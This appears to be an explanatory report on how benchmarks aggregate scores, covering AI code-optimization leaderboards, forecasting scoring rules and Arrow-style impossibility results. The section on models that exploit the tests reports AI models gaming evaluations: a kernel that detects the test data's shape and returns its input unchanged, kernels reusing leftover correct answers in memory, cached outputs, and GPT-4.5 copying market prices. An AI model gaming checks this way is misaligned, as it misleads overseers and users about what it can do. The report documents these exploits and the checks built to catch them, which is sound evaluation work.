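SWE-fficiency also treats a failed patch as no change, but it then compares the unchanged program with the expert's. If the expert's program is much faster, the failed patch scores close to zero, whereas a comparison with the original program would show no loss.

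### Accelerate Bench: two averages and two leaders

The current version of Accelerate Bench, from November 2026, tests 16 agents. Each agent is a model combined with a harness, either OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. The agent has up to eight hours per task to edit, run and test the program, which is then scored on hidden inputs. The table shows six of the agents.

| Agent | Average time saved | Geometric mean speed-up | Tasks with speed-up of at least 1.25 | Tasks with speed-up of at least 10 |
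|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.83 | 32 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 3.94 | 27 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 2.42 | 25 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.5% | 2.47 | 22 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40.1% | 2.28 | 21 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 39.7% | 2.20 | 21 | 3 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads on time saved, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads on the geometric mean. Kimi K3 is ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol on the geometric mean but well behind it on time saved.

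Choosing between the two columns amounts to choosing between the geometric and harmonic means, as in the argument over SPEC, because the harmonic mean speed-up is one divided by the average share of the running time that remains. For Sonnet, an average of 32.6% remains, so its harmonic mean speed-up is 1/0.326, or 3.07, while Opus's is 2.46. Ranking agents by average time saved therefore always gives the same order as ranking them by harmonic mean speed-up.

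As with SPEC, the geometric mean gives much more weight to a few very large speed-ups. In the earlier version of the benchmark, two of the 32 tasks accounted for 22% of all the time saved but 38% of the total on the logarithmic scale that determines the geometric mean.

### How much of the difference is noise

Opus's lead on the geometric mean is only 3%, and it would disappear if one of Opus's 32 speed-ups had been 2.5 times smaller. Kimi K3's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol would disappear if one of Kimi K3's speed-ups had been about half as large. A single broken program could easily have this effect, and Liu and colleagues ran most agents only once per task, so neither lead is good evidence that one agent is better than the other.

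The differences in time saved are larger but also more uncertain. Scoring the same finished programs again changes an agent's average by about 1.5 percentage points. When Liu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra and Tencent's Hy4-Preview on all the tasks three times, the averages had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. If other agents vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of roughly 3.5 to 6 points, so even Sol's 6.7-point lead over Kimi K3 could be partly luck.

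The choice of tasks adds uncertainty. Sonnet leads Opus by 8.0 points, but the 95% interval runs from 0.0 to 17.3. Sonnet's lead over each non-Claude agent is much more certain, since the low end of every interval is at least 13.4 points. Below the two Claude agents, none of the differences between neighbors in the ranking is statistically clear.

Most of the gap between Sonnet and Opus comes from three runs that Opus did not finish. Anthropic's safety classifiers, which screen requests for dangerous content, flagged the sessions as related to cybersecurity or biology. The tasks involved ordinary scientific programs, such as one that searches telescope data for pulsars. Claude Code would normally have passed the flagged requests to another Claude model, but the researchers' setup sent every request to Opus 5.5, so the runs ended and counted as failures.

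On the other 29 tasks, Opus saved 65.6%. If we give it Sonnet's results on the three stopped tasks, it saves 65.2% overall, 2.2 points less than Sonnet and well within the noise. The same substitution would raise Opus's geometric mean from 3.94 to at least 4.3 and widen its lead on that measure. Counting the stopped runs as failures makes sense for a customer whose work would have stopped in the same way, but it is a poor measure of how well Opus can optimize a program.

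### Slow baselines

A speed-up also depends on how well tuned the old program was. Liu and colleagues tested this by changing only the build and run settings of the original programs. The better settings made the molecular simulator GROMACS 2.23 times as fast, but no other program more than 1.25 times as fast. In its three runs on GROMACS, GPT-6 Astra had reached speed-ups of 2.18 to 2.21, so eight hours of work by an agent achieved about as much on that task as changing the settings.

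With this better-configured baseline, every agent's average time saved falls by 0.5 to 2.4 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash drops from 40.1% to 37.7% and GLM-5.3 from 39.7% to 38.3%, so the two change places. Both baselines were fair to both agents. The gaps between the agents, 0.4 points before and 0.6 after, are far smaller than the noise, so the swap is not evidence that either agent is better.

Changing the baseline should not change the ranking under a geometric mean, but it can when broken programs are scored as 1×. Suppose better settings make the original program twice as fast. An agent that had doubled the original's speed drops from 2× to 1× on that task, while an agent that broke the program still gets 1×. The two agents now tie on that task, which can reverse their overall order.

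The baseline matters much more on KernelBench. Since 2020, NVIDIA's graphics chips have supported TF32, a faster but slightly less precise way of multiplying matrices. PyTorch users can switch it on with one line of code, but KernelBench's baseline ran without it. A model could therefore get a large speed-up just by writing a kernel that used TF32. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) switched TF32 on for the baseline, which made PyTorch more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the problems. It also added stricter correctness tests.

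With both the new baseline and the stricter tests, the geometric mean speed-up of GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels went from 43% faster than PyTorch on average to 12% slower. On tasks that combine several operations, the new baseline alone lowered the speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and the stricter tests lowered it further to 0.85. GPT-5.5 still came first, but the slow baseline had made AI-written kernels appear to beat PyTorch on average when they didn't. Using the geometric mean can keep a bad reference from changing the ranking, but the reported speed-ups will still be distorted.

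Speed-ups also don't measure other resources, such as memory. GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more peak memory than PyTorch in 28% of cases. A developer who trains a model only for speed has no reason to prevent this, even though a program that runs out of memory will fail.

An expert's version can also be a weak reference. If it is hardly faster than the original program, an agent can match it by changing nothing. The audit of GSO and SWE-fficiency ran the experts' programs three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. The expert's version was faster than the original every time on 91 of GSO's 102 tasks and 470 of SWE-fficiency's 498. On SWE-Perf, a third benchmark of this kind, it was faster every time on only 48 of 140 tasks, and the typical improvement was close to zero.

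GSO is meant to include only improvements of at least 20%, with a slightly lower limit for some tests, but only 39 of its tasks met the original standard on every machine and in every round. Across GSO and SWE-fficiency, 450 tasks met their benchmark's original standard this consistently, and at least one of ten public agents matched or beat the expert on 384 of them. As agents improve, benchmarks that give no credit for exceeding the expert's speed will have more trouble separating the best agents.

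### Models that exploit the tests

A slow baseline inflates scores even when nobody cheats. KernelBench also has well-documented cases in which a model passed the test without doing the required computation. One task asks for a faster version of ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench's test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the correct output was the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that detected the shape of the test data and returned the data unchanged, which gave a 374-fold speed-up.

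Raising the speed-up on one of the 100 single-operation tasks from 1 to 374 increases their geometric mean by about 6%. Matrix300 had a similar effect on SPEC's average, but the compiled program still did the multiplication. Zhang and colleagues now repeat each test with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and a kernel must pass every version. On the single-operation tasks, these checks alone lowered GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 1.37 to 1.17.

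Other exploits came from faults in the testing software. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained to write kernels, reports that KernelBench ran the PyTorch version immediately before the model's kernel and could reuse the same memory for the kernel's output. The correct answer might still be there, so a kernel that calculated only part of it could pass. This fault is especially serious in training, because a model rewarded for speed will learn to do less of the calculation. The researchers fixed it before training their model. They also enlarged many of the test inputs, which had been so small that starting the kernel took up much of the measured time.

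In the best-known case, from February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced an AI system whose kernels were supposedly 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. Other programmers soon found that some of the fastest kernels did not do the required work. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, and it revised its claims. Nobody has shown that Sakana intended the exploit, but it had published the speed-ups without noticing that they were false. Shetty and colleagues cite Sakana's paper when they warn about agents that get around tests in unintended ways.

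KernelGenBench checks whether a program uses the kernel the model wrote for it. It looks for forbidden calls to existing functions, then replaces the kernel with one that does nothing and runs the program again. If the output stays the same, the kernel didn't produce it. The checks caught 13 shortcuts when models had one attempt per task and 30 when they had up to five. In one case, a model wrote a kernel but got the answer from PyTorch's own function. All but one of the 30 were on tasks taken from PyTorch, where a ready-made function is easy to call. Zang and colleagues count these programs as failures.

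GSO's developers found similar problems while building their benchmark. Some early tests called the same function repeatedly with the same input to get a more reliable timing, so models stored the first answer and returned it again. The developers removed the repeated calls and added more varied inputs. They also instruct agents not to optimize only for the inputs in the example test, and check each patch on further tests.

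These checks matter more now that agents can solve many of the tasks. In the original study, the best model succeeded on fewer than 5% of GSO's tasks. By the end of April 2026, the leaderboard had Claude Opus 4.6 at 41.2%, GPT-5.2 at 27.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 26.5%.

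## Forecasting: scores relative to a reference forecast

Forecasters choose which probabilities to report, and some scores that use a reference forecast give them a reason to report probabilities they don't believe. The same applies to AI forecasters, because developers can train a model to give whatever probabilities score best.

### The Brier score and honest reporting

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is (f − o)², where f is the reported probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a report of 50% always scores 0.25. A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects a score of

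p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term reflects uncertainty about the event itself and does not depend on the report. The term (f − p)² is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise, so only an honest report gives the best expected score. A scoring rule with this property is strictly proper. If another report can match the honest one but none can beat it, the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

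Small changes to the scoring rule can remove this property. If the score is the absolute error |f − o|, a forecaster who believes the probability is p expects an error of p + f(1 − 2p). When p is 60%, this falls as f rises, so the best report is 100%.

### Dividing by the reference's score

Some questions are harder than others, so a raw Brier score depends partly on which questions a forecaster answered. Weather researchers often correct for this with a skill score:

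1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference's Brier score).

A skill score gives a perfect forecast 1, the reference forecast 0, and anything worse than the reference a negative score. Researchers rescale Atari scores the same way, with random play as the 0 and a human player as the 1. In weather forecasting, the reference is typically based on how often the event happened in the past. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that such skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper.

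A single question is enough to show the problem. The reference says 20% and the forecaster believes 50%. The reference's Brier score will be 0.8² = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.2² = 0.04 if it doesn't. A forecaster who reports f therefore expects a ratio of

0.5 × (1 − f)²/0.64 + 0.5 × f²/0.04.

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − f)/0.64 = f/0.04, so f/(1 − f) = 1/16. The best report is f = 1/17, or about 6%.

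| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected skill score | Expected Brier score minus the reference's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.445 | 0.26 | +0.105 |
| 20%, copying the reference | 0.340 | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, honest | 0.250 | −2.32 | −0.090 |

Of the three reports, the honest one has the best expected Brier score but the worst expected skill score. The 6% report has a positive expected skill score even though the forecaster expects it to be less accurate than the reference.

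Division has this effect because it multiplies the forecaster's squared error by 25 if the event doesn't happen but by only about 1.6 if it does. Errors are penalized most when the reference turns out to be nearly right, so the forecaster should shift the report even further toward the outcome the reference favors. In general, the best odds to report are the forecaster's true odds multiplied by the square of the reference's odds. A reference that is always 50% doesn't distort the best report, because its score is 0.25 whatever happens.

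Subtracting the reference's score avoids the problem. If the reference forecast is r, the expected difference is (f − p)² − (r − p)². The forecaster can't affect the second term, so the best report is again f = p. In the example, an honest report gives an expected difference of −0.09, the lowest possible.

### Adding up the errors first

A benchmark can also add up the errors on many questions before dividing by the reference's total. That total depends less on any one outcome, which weakens the incentive to misreport. The table gives the best report for a forecaster who answers several independent questions like the one above and believes the probability is 50% on each, when the reference forecast is 20%.

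| Number of questions | Best report on each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 13.9% |
| 5 | 35.0% |
| 10 | 44.5% |
| 100 | 49.6% |

According to Gneiting and Raftery, Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. They reject a 2004 claim that the Brier skill score is proper, saying that the claim rests on unjustified approximations.

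Adding questions moves the best report away from 6% only if the questions are independent and the benchmark divides once, after adding up the errors. A hundred questions that all turn out the same way are equivalent to one. If the benchmark instead calculates a ratio for each question and averages the ratios, the best report stays at 6% however many questions there are.

Readers can't tell from the name "skill score" whether a score is proper. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests AI agents by replaying world events, includes a proof that its "Brier skill score" is strictly proper, even for forecasts that leave some probability unassigned. A ratio of Brier scores on a single question can be strictly proper only if the divisor is the same for every outcome.

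### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench, a leaderboard run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI models for probabilities on 500 questions per round. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the other half from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. New rounds start every two weeks, so models released at different times answer different questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) introduced a Brier score adjusted for each question's difficulty to compare these models.

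*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's code and data, reports that for market questions the main leaderboard subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Subtracting this error keeps honest reporting the best strategy on each question. *Beyond Brier* points out that the subtraction also can't reorder forecasters who answered the same questions, since it changes all their scores equally.

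For the generated questions, the Institute uses a statistical model that estimates question difficulty and forecaster ability together. A forecaster's own results affect the difficulty estimates, but only slightly with many entries on the board. Dominus cites the Institute's simulations, in which the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score and 0.78 for a Brier skill score.

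However, the headline number, the Brier Index, is improper. The Institute began publishing it in March 2026 and defines it as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. On a single question, the square root turns the Brier score into the absolute error, so a forecaster who believes 70% gets the best expected score by reporting 100%. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) at first described the index as strictly proper, on the grounds that it always improves when the Brier score does. Readers objected, and the Institute published a correction on March 5.

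This matters little in practice. With ten independent questions, the best report is already very close to 70%, and ForecastBench uses hundreds. Kučinskas and colleagues also note that the benchmark averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so the index ranks models in the same order as the average Brier score does. A developer who cares only about rank therefore has no new reason to misreport.

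The reference can still change the published numbers. To turn an adjusted market score into an index, ForecastBench adds back the market's average squared error over all its resolved questions. This average rose by more than a third between April and August 2026. As a result, the market index of a group of superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) fell from 80.3 to 75.6, even though they made all their forecasts in July 2024 and their adjusted score did not change.

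### Copying the market price

A proper score rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, even if they took that belief from the reference. On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, the instructions for a market question include a recent market price. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied it. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. It outranked every other AI model on market questions, including several newer ones.

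Copying the market price works because most entries would do better if they submitted it unchanged. Dominus calculated that an entry that did this would have had a market index of about 70.9 in August 2026, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher. In a wider test of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The Institute's own baseline models had a median index of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so most of their apparent skill came from the price in the prompt.

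GPT-4.5's copying is documented, but nobody has shown that OpenAI trained the model to do it. Some anonymous entries also track the market closely. Dominus cautions that this doesn't show how they produced their forecasts, and suggests marking the copier's score on the leaderboard so readers can see which entries add information beyond the market price.

Copying the crowd's forecast was an even better strategy for market questions that had not yet resolved. According to ForecastBench (2025), the benchmark at that time scored these questions against the crowd's forecast until they resolved, so forecasters got the best score by submitting that forecast, whatever they believed.

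The adjustment must also support comparisons between people and AI systems that never answered the same questions. In July 2026 the Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasting services, had already objected in April, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that such comparisons are extrapolated. Subtracting the market's error is fair only if a forecaster's advantage over the market doesn't depend on how hard the question is. But Dominus found that when the market's error rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about two thirds of a unit, so entries with hard questions look better. For the superforecasters' mix of questions, though, correcting for this changed the adjusted score by only 0.0006, far less than their lead of 0.0173 over the market.

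### Metaculus's baseline and peer scores

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This log score is strictly proper, like the Brier score, but penalizes confident errors much more. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two versions that use a reference.

The baseline score compares a forecast with one that gives every outcome the same probability. For a yes-or-no question it equals 100 × ln(2q)/ln 2, where q is the probability given to the actual outcome, so q = 50% scores 0 and q = 100% scores 100. Dividing by the constant ln 2 keeps the score proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% expects +28 points for reporting 80%, +21 for reporting 90% and −34 for reporting 99%.

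The peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. Forecasters can't raise their expected peer score by misreporting their beliefs, as long as the others don't react to their reports. The peer scores on each question add up to zero, so they measure how well each participant did relative to the others, not whether any of them forecast well.

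Properness can also depend on timing. Metaculus averages scores over the whole period a question is open, and if the question resolves early, it scores the remaining time as zero. For example, the question of whether anyone new will walk on the Moon before 2030 can resolve early only as a yes. Without that rule, a forecaster could expect a better score by reporting nearly 100% at first and lowering the figure later.

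Tournament prizes are slightly improper. Each forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total peer score, and a negative total earns nothing. In a tournament with one question, if everyone including the forecaster believes 50%, an honest report gets a peer score of 0 and no prize. A report of 70% gets +34 or −51 with equal probability. Its expected peer score is negative, but it has an even chance of winning a prize and otherwise earns nothing, the same as the honest report. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. That description is reasonable for a forecaster with a large expected total, because one question then changes the squared total almost in proportion to its score.

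This method replaced an older one in March 2024. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen had criticized earlier Metaculus tournaments for rewarding people who distorted their probabilities to finish in the top few places. They also found that the scoring rule of another site, Good Judgment Open, was not proper.

### Maximizing the chance of first place

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting honestly, but a forecaster who only wants to come first can do better by misreporting. Suppose eleven forecasters all believe that an event has a probability of 60%. If they all report 60%, they tie, and each has a one in eleven chance of winning the tie-break. If one of them reports 65% instead, that forecaster wins outright whenever the event happens. This raises their chance of winning to 60% and worsens their expected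 Brier score by only 0.0025.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) studies contests in which the highest total score wins. A weak forecaster gains by reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe, because this makes their total more variable and increases their chance of a lucky win. The paper cites winners of real competitions who did this to improve their chances.

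Monroe and colleagues prove that, contrary to what many people assumed, having enough questions doesn't remove the problem when one forecaster is far better than the rest. The leader then has a better chance of winning by moving toward the others' reports. Suppose the leader knows that each of 32 events has a 90% chance of happening, while every rival knows nothing and reports 50%. With honest reports, the leader loses if more than 30% of the events fail to happen. Reporting 70% instead raises that threshold to 40%, because the errors on those events are smaller.

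The leader gains very little from distorting every forecast by as much as 20 percentage points. In this example, an honest leader loses about once in 1,200 contests, and one who reports 70% loses about once in 180,000. The incentive to exaggerate matters more for leaderboards, because a developer with a mediocre model has much more to gain from a lucky result. The paper also shows that two contestants will report almost honestly if neither expects to be far ahead and each is sufficiently uncertain about the other's reports. There is no evidence that developers have used either strategy on ForecastBench.

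### Time-series leaderboards

Leaderboards for time-series models test forecasts of quantities such as electricity demand or shop sales, and they usually divide each model's error by that of Seasonal Naive, the forecast that repeats last season's values. fev-bench turns the ratios into a skill score for model j:

Sⱼ = 1 − exp[(1/R) × Σ ln clip(Eᵣⱼ/Eᵣ₀, 0.01, 100)].

Here R is the number of tasks, Eᵣⱼ is the model's error on task r, and Eᵣ₀ is Seasonal Naive's. The clip function keeps each ratio between 0.01 and 100. The skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean of the clipped ratios, so a score of 40% means the model's error is typically 40% lower than Seasonal Naive's. With 100 tasks, raising one ratio from 1 to the limit of 100 increases the geometric mean by less than 5%.

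The error Eᵣⱼ already contains another reference. For single-number forecasts, fev-bench uses the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, which divides the errors on each series by the average error that Seasonal Naive would have made on the series' past values. Those values are known before the forecast, so this division can't reward misreporting. Dividing by Seasonal Naive's error on the test period can in principle reward it, as the Brier skill score does, because that error depends on what happens after the forecast. Most tasks pool many forecasts before dividing, so the effect should be small, and there is no sign that anyone has exploited it.

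*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) covers 97 combinations of dataset, time interval and forecast length. It divided errors by Seasonal Naive's but based its overall ranking on average ranks, to keep any one dataset from having too much influence. The ranks used CRPS, an error measure that compares the whole predicted distribution with the actual value. A later change to the leaderboard's code (*src/utils.py*) switched to MASE and the geometric mean for combining results.

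The geometric mean is the better choice here because an arithmetic mean of error ratios favors the reference, as it does with ratios of running times. Davydenko and Fildes made this argument for forecasting in 2013. An arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean, so a model that ties with the reference by the geometric mean can look worse by the arithmetic mean but never better.

fev-bench's geometric mean prevents this bias only between tasks. Within a task, MASE is still an arithmetic mean of scaled errors, so a unit of error counts for more on a series that Seasonal Naive used to predict well.

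### Rankings that change with the rule

fev-bench's mean win rates and skill scores disagree about several models. The table shows results from the benchmark's paper for forecasts that give a range of probable values.

| Model | Mean win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| FlowState | 73.3% | 39.9% |
| Toto-1.0 | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% |
| Statistical ensemble | 45.5% | 20.7% |
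| CatBoost | 34.4% | 23.0% |

The skill score reverses the order of the top three and puts CatBoost ahead of the statistical ensemble. TabPFN-TS probably does better on skill because it can use additional information, such as planned promotions, which most of its rivals ignore. Shchur and colleagues found that using this information raised the model's skill score from 34.1% to 42.5% on 42 tasks that include it. A win rate gives no extra credit for large margins on those tasks.

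Scaled error and average rank can disagree much more. BOOM is a benchmark that compares forecasts with a simple method called Naive. On the *BOOM leaderboard*, the statistical method AutoETS has a scaled CRPS of 1.975, nearly twice Naive's error and the worst of the 14 models. Yet its average rank is 10.96, better than Naive's 11.78. This would happen if AutoETS usually did slightly better than Naive but sometimes failed badly. In GIFT-Eval's 2024 results for sales data, a model called TFT had the lowest relative CRPS of the 18 models shown, at 0.364, but only the eighth-best average rank. TimesFM had the best average rank, with a relative CRPS of 0.365.

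These examples show that a leaderboard's makers have to decide whether occasional large failures should count for more than frequent small wins. They compare average errors with ranks or win rates, so they don't show how often switching from an arithmetic to a geometric mean would reorder models.

Adding strong models to fev-bench also lowers the win rates of older ones, as on HELM, but leaves their skill scores unchanged. The fev-bench paper tested 21 models, and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the leaderboard had grown to 29 methods by September 2026, with TimesFM-3 and two versions of Chronos-2 among those at the top.

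### Missing and disqualified results

fev-bench's rules for missing results create incentives of their own. If a model crashes on a task, it gets Seasonal Naive's error. A developer whose model does worse than Seasonal Naive on a task would therefore gain if the model crashed there.

Developers of pretrained models must also report any task whose data they used in training. Shchur and colleagues replace the model's result on such a task with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model. This removes the benefit of training on the task's data without disqualifying the model. But the developer of a model weaker than Chronos-Bolt could improve its score by falsely reporting overlap, and the developer of a stronger model could do so by hiding real overlap. No developer is known to have done either deliberately. The researchers also left out one model with too many overlapping tasks, then dropped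 the ten tasks for which overlap had been reported for any remaining model. The ranking stayed the same.

Errors in the reference can be harmless if the leaderboard averages relative scores with a geometric mean, because correcting the reference then doesn't reorder the other models. Average ranks can still change. When GIFT-Eval corrected the scores of Naive and Seasonal Naive in July 2025, a few models near the bottom moved, including AutoETS and Timer, which each dropped two places. Such changes are possible because the two simple methods are also on the list and can move past weak models.

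## Which aggregation rules keep a ranking honest

Under most aggregation rules, unlike the geometric mean, errors in the reference can change the ranking. The table compares the rules by what can change their rankings and which improvements they reward. A ratio is a model's result divided by a fixed reference's result, and higher ratios are better. Changing a task's unit multiplies every result on that task, including the reference's, by the same number.

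| Rule | Unchanged by a new reference | Unchanged by new units | Unchanged by added models | Protected against one extreme task | What it pays a developer to improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of ratios | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the result is very low | Tasks where the reference is weak, or that already go well |
| Geometric mean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | The task with the cheapest percentage gain |
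| Harmonic mean of ratios | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the result is very high | The worst results |
| Total of raw results | No reference | No | Yes | No | Tasks with the largest numbers |
| Median of ratios | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tasks just below the best rival's median |
| Interquartile mean of ratios | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tasks in the middle half |
| Capped mean of ratios | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tasks still below the cap |
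| Win rate against one model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Narrow losses to the reference model |
| Mean win rate | No reference | Yes | No | Yes | Tasks where many rivals are slightly ahead |
| Pairwise majority | No reference | Yes | Yes, for any two models | Yes | Narrow losses to rivals that win most tasks |
| Difference from a reference | Yes | No | Yes | Only if results have limits | Any task, with equal credit per raw point |

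### References, units and added models

All six rules with a "no" in the first column fail on the same small example:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Model B | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| First reference | 20 | 20 | 1 | 200 |
| Second reference | 1 | 200 | 20 | 20 |

With the first reference, A's ratios are 1, 1, 10 and 0.05, and B's are 0.5, 0.5, 20 and 0.1. Switching to the second reference swaps the two models' scores under every rule, so the leader changes.

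| Rule | A, first reference | B, first reference | Leader, first reference | Leader, second reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.01 | 5.28 | B | A |
| Harmonic mean | 0.18 | 0.28 | B | A |
| Median or interquartile mean | 1.00 | 0.50 | A | B |
| Mean capped at 1 | 0.76 | 0.53 | A | B |
| Win rate against the reference | 50% | 25% | A | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.84 | 0.84 | tie | tie |

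The median and the interquartile mean are the same here because both average the middle two of the four scores. The geometric mean ties A and B under any reference because their raw scores have the same product.

Subtracting a reference's results also leaves the order unchanged, as long as every model does the same tasks, but the order still depends on the units used for each task. Suppose A scores 3 and 5 on two tasks, B scores 4 and 3, and the reference scores 2 on both. After subtraction, A leads 4 to 3 in total. If the first task switches to a unit ten times smaller, its scores become 30, 40 and 20, and B leads 21 to 13. Raw totals have the same problem, since A leads 8 to 7 before the switch and B leads 43 to 35 after it. Dividing by the reference's score avoids this because a change of unit multiplies both scores by the same factor, which cancels.

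The entries for added models assume that the reference doesn't depend on which models are listed. If organizers rescale each task between the best and worst listed models, as TML-Bench does, adding a new worst model can change how much a task counts. Adding models can also change the order of two existing models under the mean win rate, as on HELM, but not under pairwise majority.

### Extreme results and targeted improvements

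The arithmetic, harmonic and geometric means react differently to one extreme ratio. Nematallah shows that if one of ten equal ratios falls to zero, the arithmetic mean drops by only 10%. There is a similar limit on how much one rising ratio can raise the harmonic mean, but the geometric mean has no limit in either direction. Multiplying one of the ten ratios by a thousand roughly doubles the geometric mean, and a single zero makes it zero.

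One extreme task score can't move a median far, but developers can still game the median through targeted training. Gordienko and colleagues show in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* that under the median, a developer gains only on tasks where the model's score can rise past the best median among its rivals, and raising the score further doesn't help. On BIG-Bench Hard, 1.04% of models could reach first place under the median by training on at most five tasks, slightly more than under the arithmetic mean.

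Under the mean win rate, overtaking a rival on a task raises the model's own win rate and lowers the rival's. Under pairwise majority, a model gains nothing by extending its lead over a rival it already beats.

### Arrow's theorem

No rule in the table has a plain "yes" in all of the first four columns. For rules that use only each task's ranking of the models, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the 20th century that some failure is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* states his conditions for voters. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply them to leaderboards, again with tasks as voters and models as candidates. With three or more models and several tasks, no rule can always produce a consistent overall ranking and also meet these four conditions:

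- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.
- Pareto: if every task ranks A above B, the leaderboard does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of A and B depends only on how each task orders those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single task always decides the order.

Three tasks are enough to show the conflict. Suppose they rank three models A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, and a rule treats all tasks and all models alike. Independence then requires the rule to resolve every two-to-one split between tasks the same way. If it follows the two tasks, it ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, which is a cycle. If it follows the single task, the cycle runs in reverse.

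Calling every such split a tie works for these three rankings but fails for others. Suppose two tasks rank the models A–B–C and the third ranks them C–A–B. A then ties with C, and C ties with B, so a consistent ranking must also tie A with B. But all three tasks put A above B, so the Pareto condition requires A to rank higher. Arrow's theorem also covers rules that treat tasks or models unequally, and the only ones that meet the other conditions let one task determine the whole ranking.

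The mean win rate gives up independence, and pairwise majority gives up the guarantee of a consistent ranking.

### What a true zero adds

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, and leaderboards usually have scores as well, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that scores don't avoid its result if each task has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Suppose two models score 50 and 40 points in a game. Subtracting 40 from each score and multiplying by 100 turns them into 1,000 and 0. Any two different scores can be turned into any other two in the same order this way, so the size of the gap means nothing. If the leaderboard's order must stay the same under all such changes, and the order of two models must depend only on their own scores, the rule can use only which model is ahead on each task, and Arrow's theorem still applies.

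If a task has a true zero, only its unit is arbitrary, so ratios between scores keep their meaning. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, prove what this allows when all scores are positive. They consider rules that put a model ahead if it is better on every task, and whose rankings don't jump because of tiny changes in the scores. Such a rule must rank models by a weighted geometric mean,

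x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ,

where x₁ to xₙ are a model's scores and no weight w is negative. Logarithms make the reason clearer. A new unit on one task adds the same constant to the logarithm of every model's score there. A weighted sum of logarithms keeps the same order after such additions, and it ranks models exactly as a weighted geometric mean does.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Fleming and Wallace's symmetry condition makes them equal, but organizers who think some tasks matter more can choose other weights, and the ranking still won't depend on the reference.

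Suppose we also require that a model rank higher if it is better on one task and no worse on any other. Weymark and Tsui show that no rule meets all the requirements if scores can be zero. For example, a geometric mean gives a model with scores of 0 and 5 the same overall score as one with 0 and 6, although the second is better.

If scores can be negative as well as positive, the only rule left is a dictatorship, in which one task decides the ranking. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a short proof of this part of Weymark and Tsui's theorem. Suppose one model scores +100 and −1 on two tasks and another scores +1 and −100. Changing each task's units can turn the first model's scores into the second's, while a third model that scores zero on both tasks stays at zero. The rule must then rank the first two models both above the third or both below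 it. Either way, a tiny result on one task outweighs a huge result on the other. Nebel shows that the same task must decide every time.

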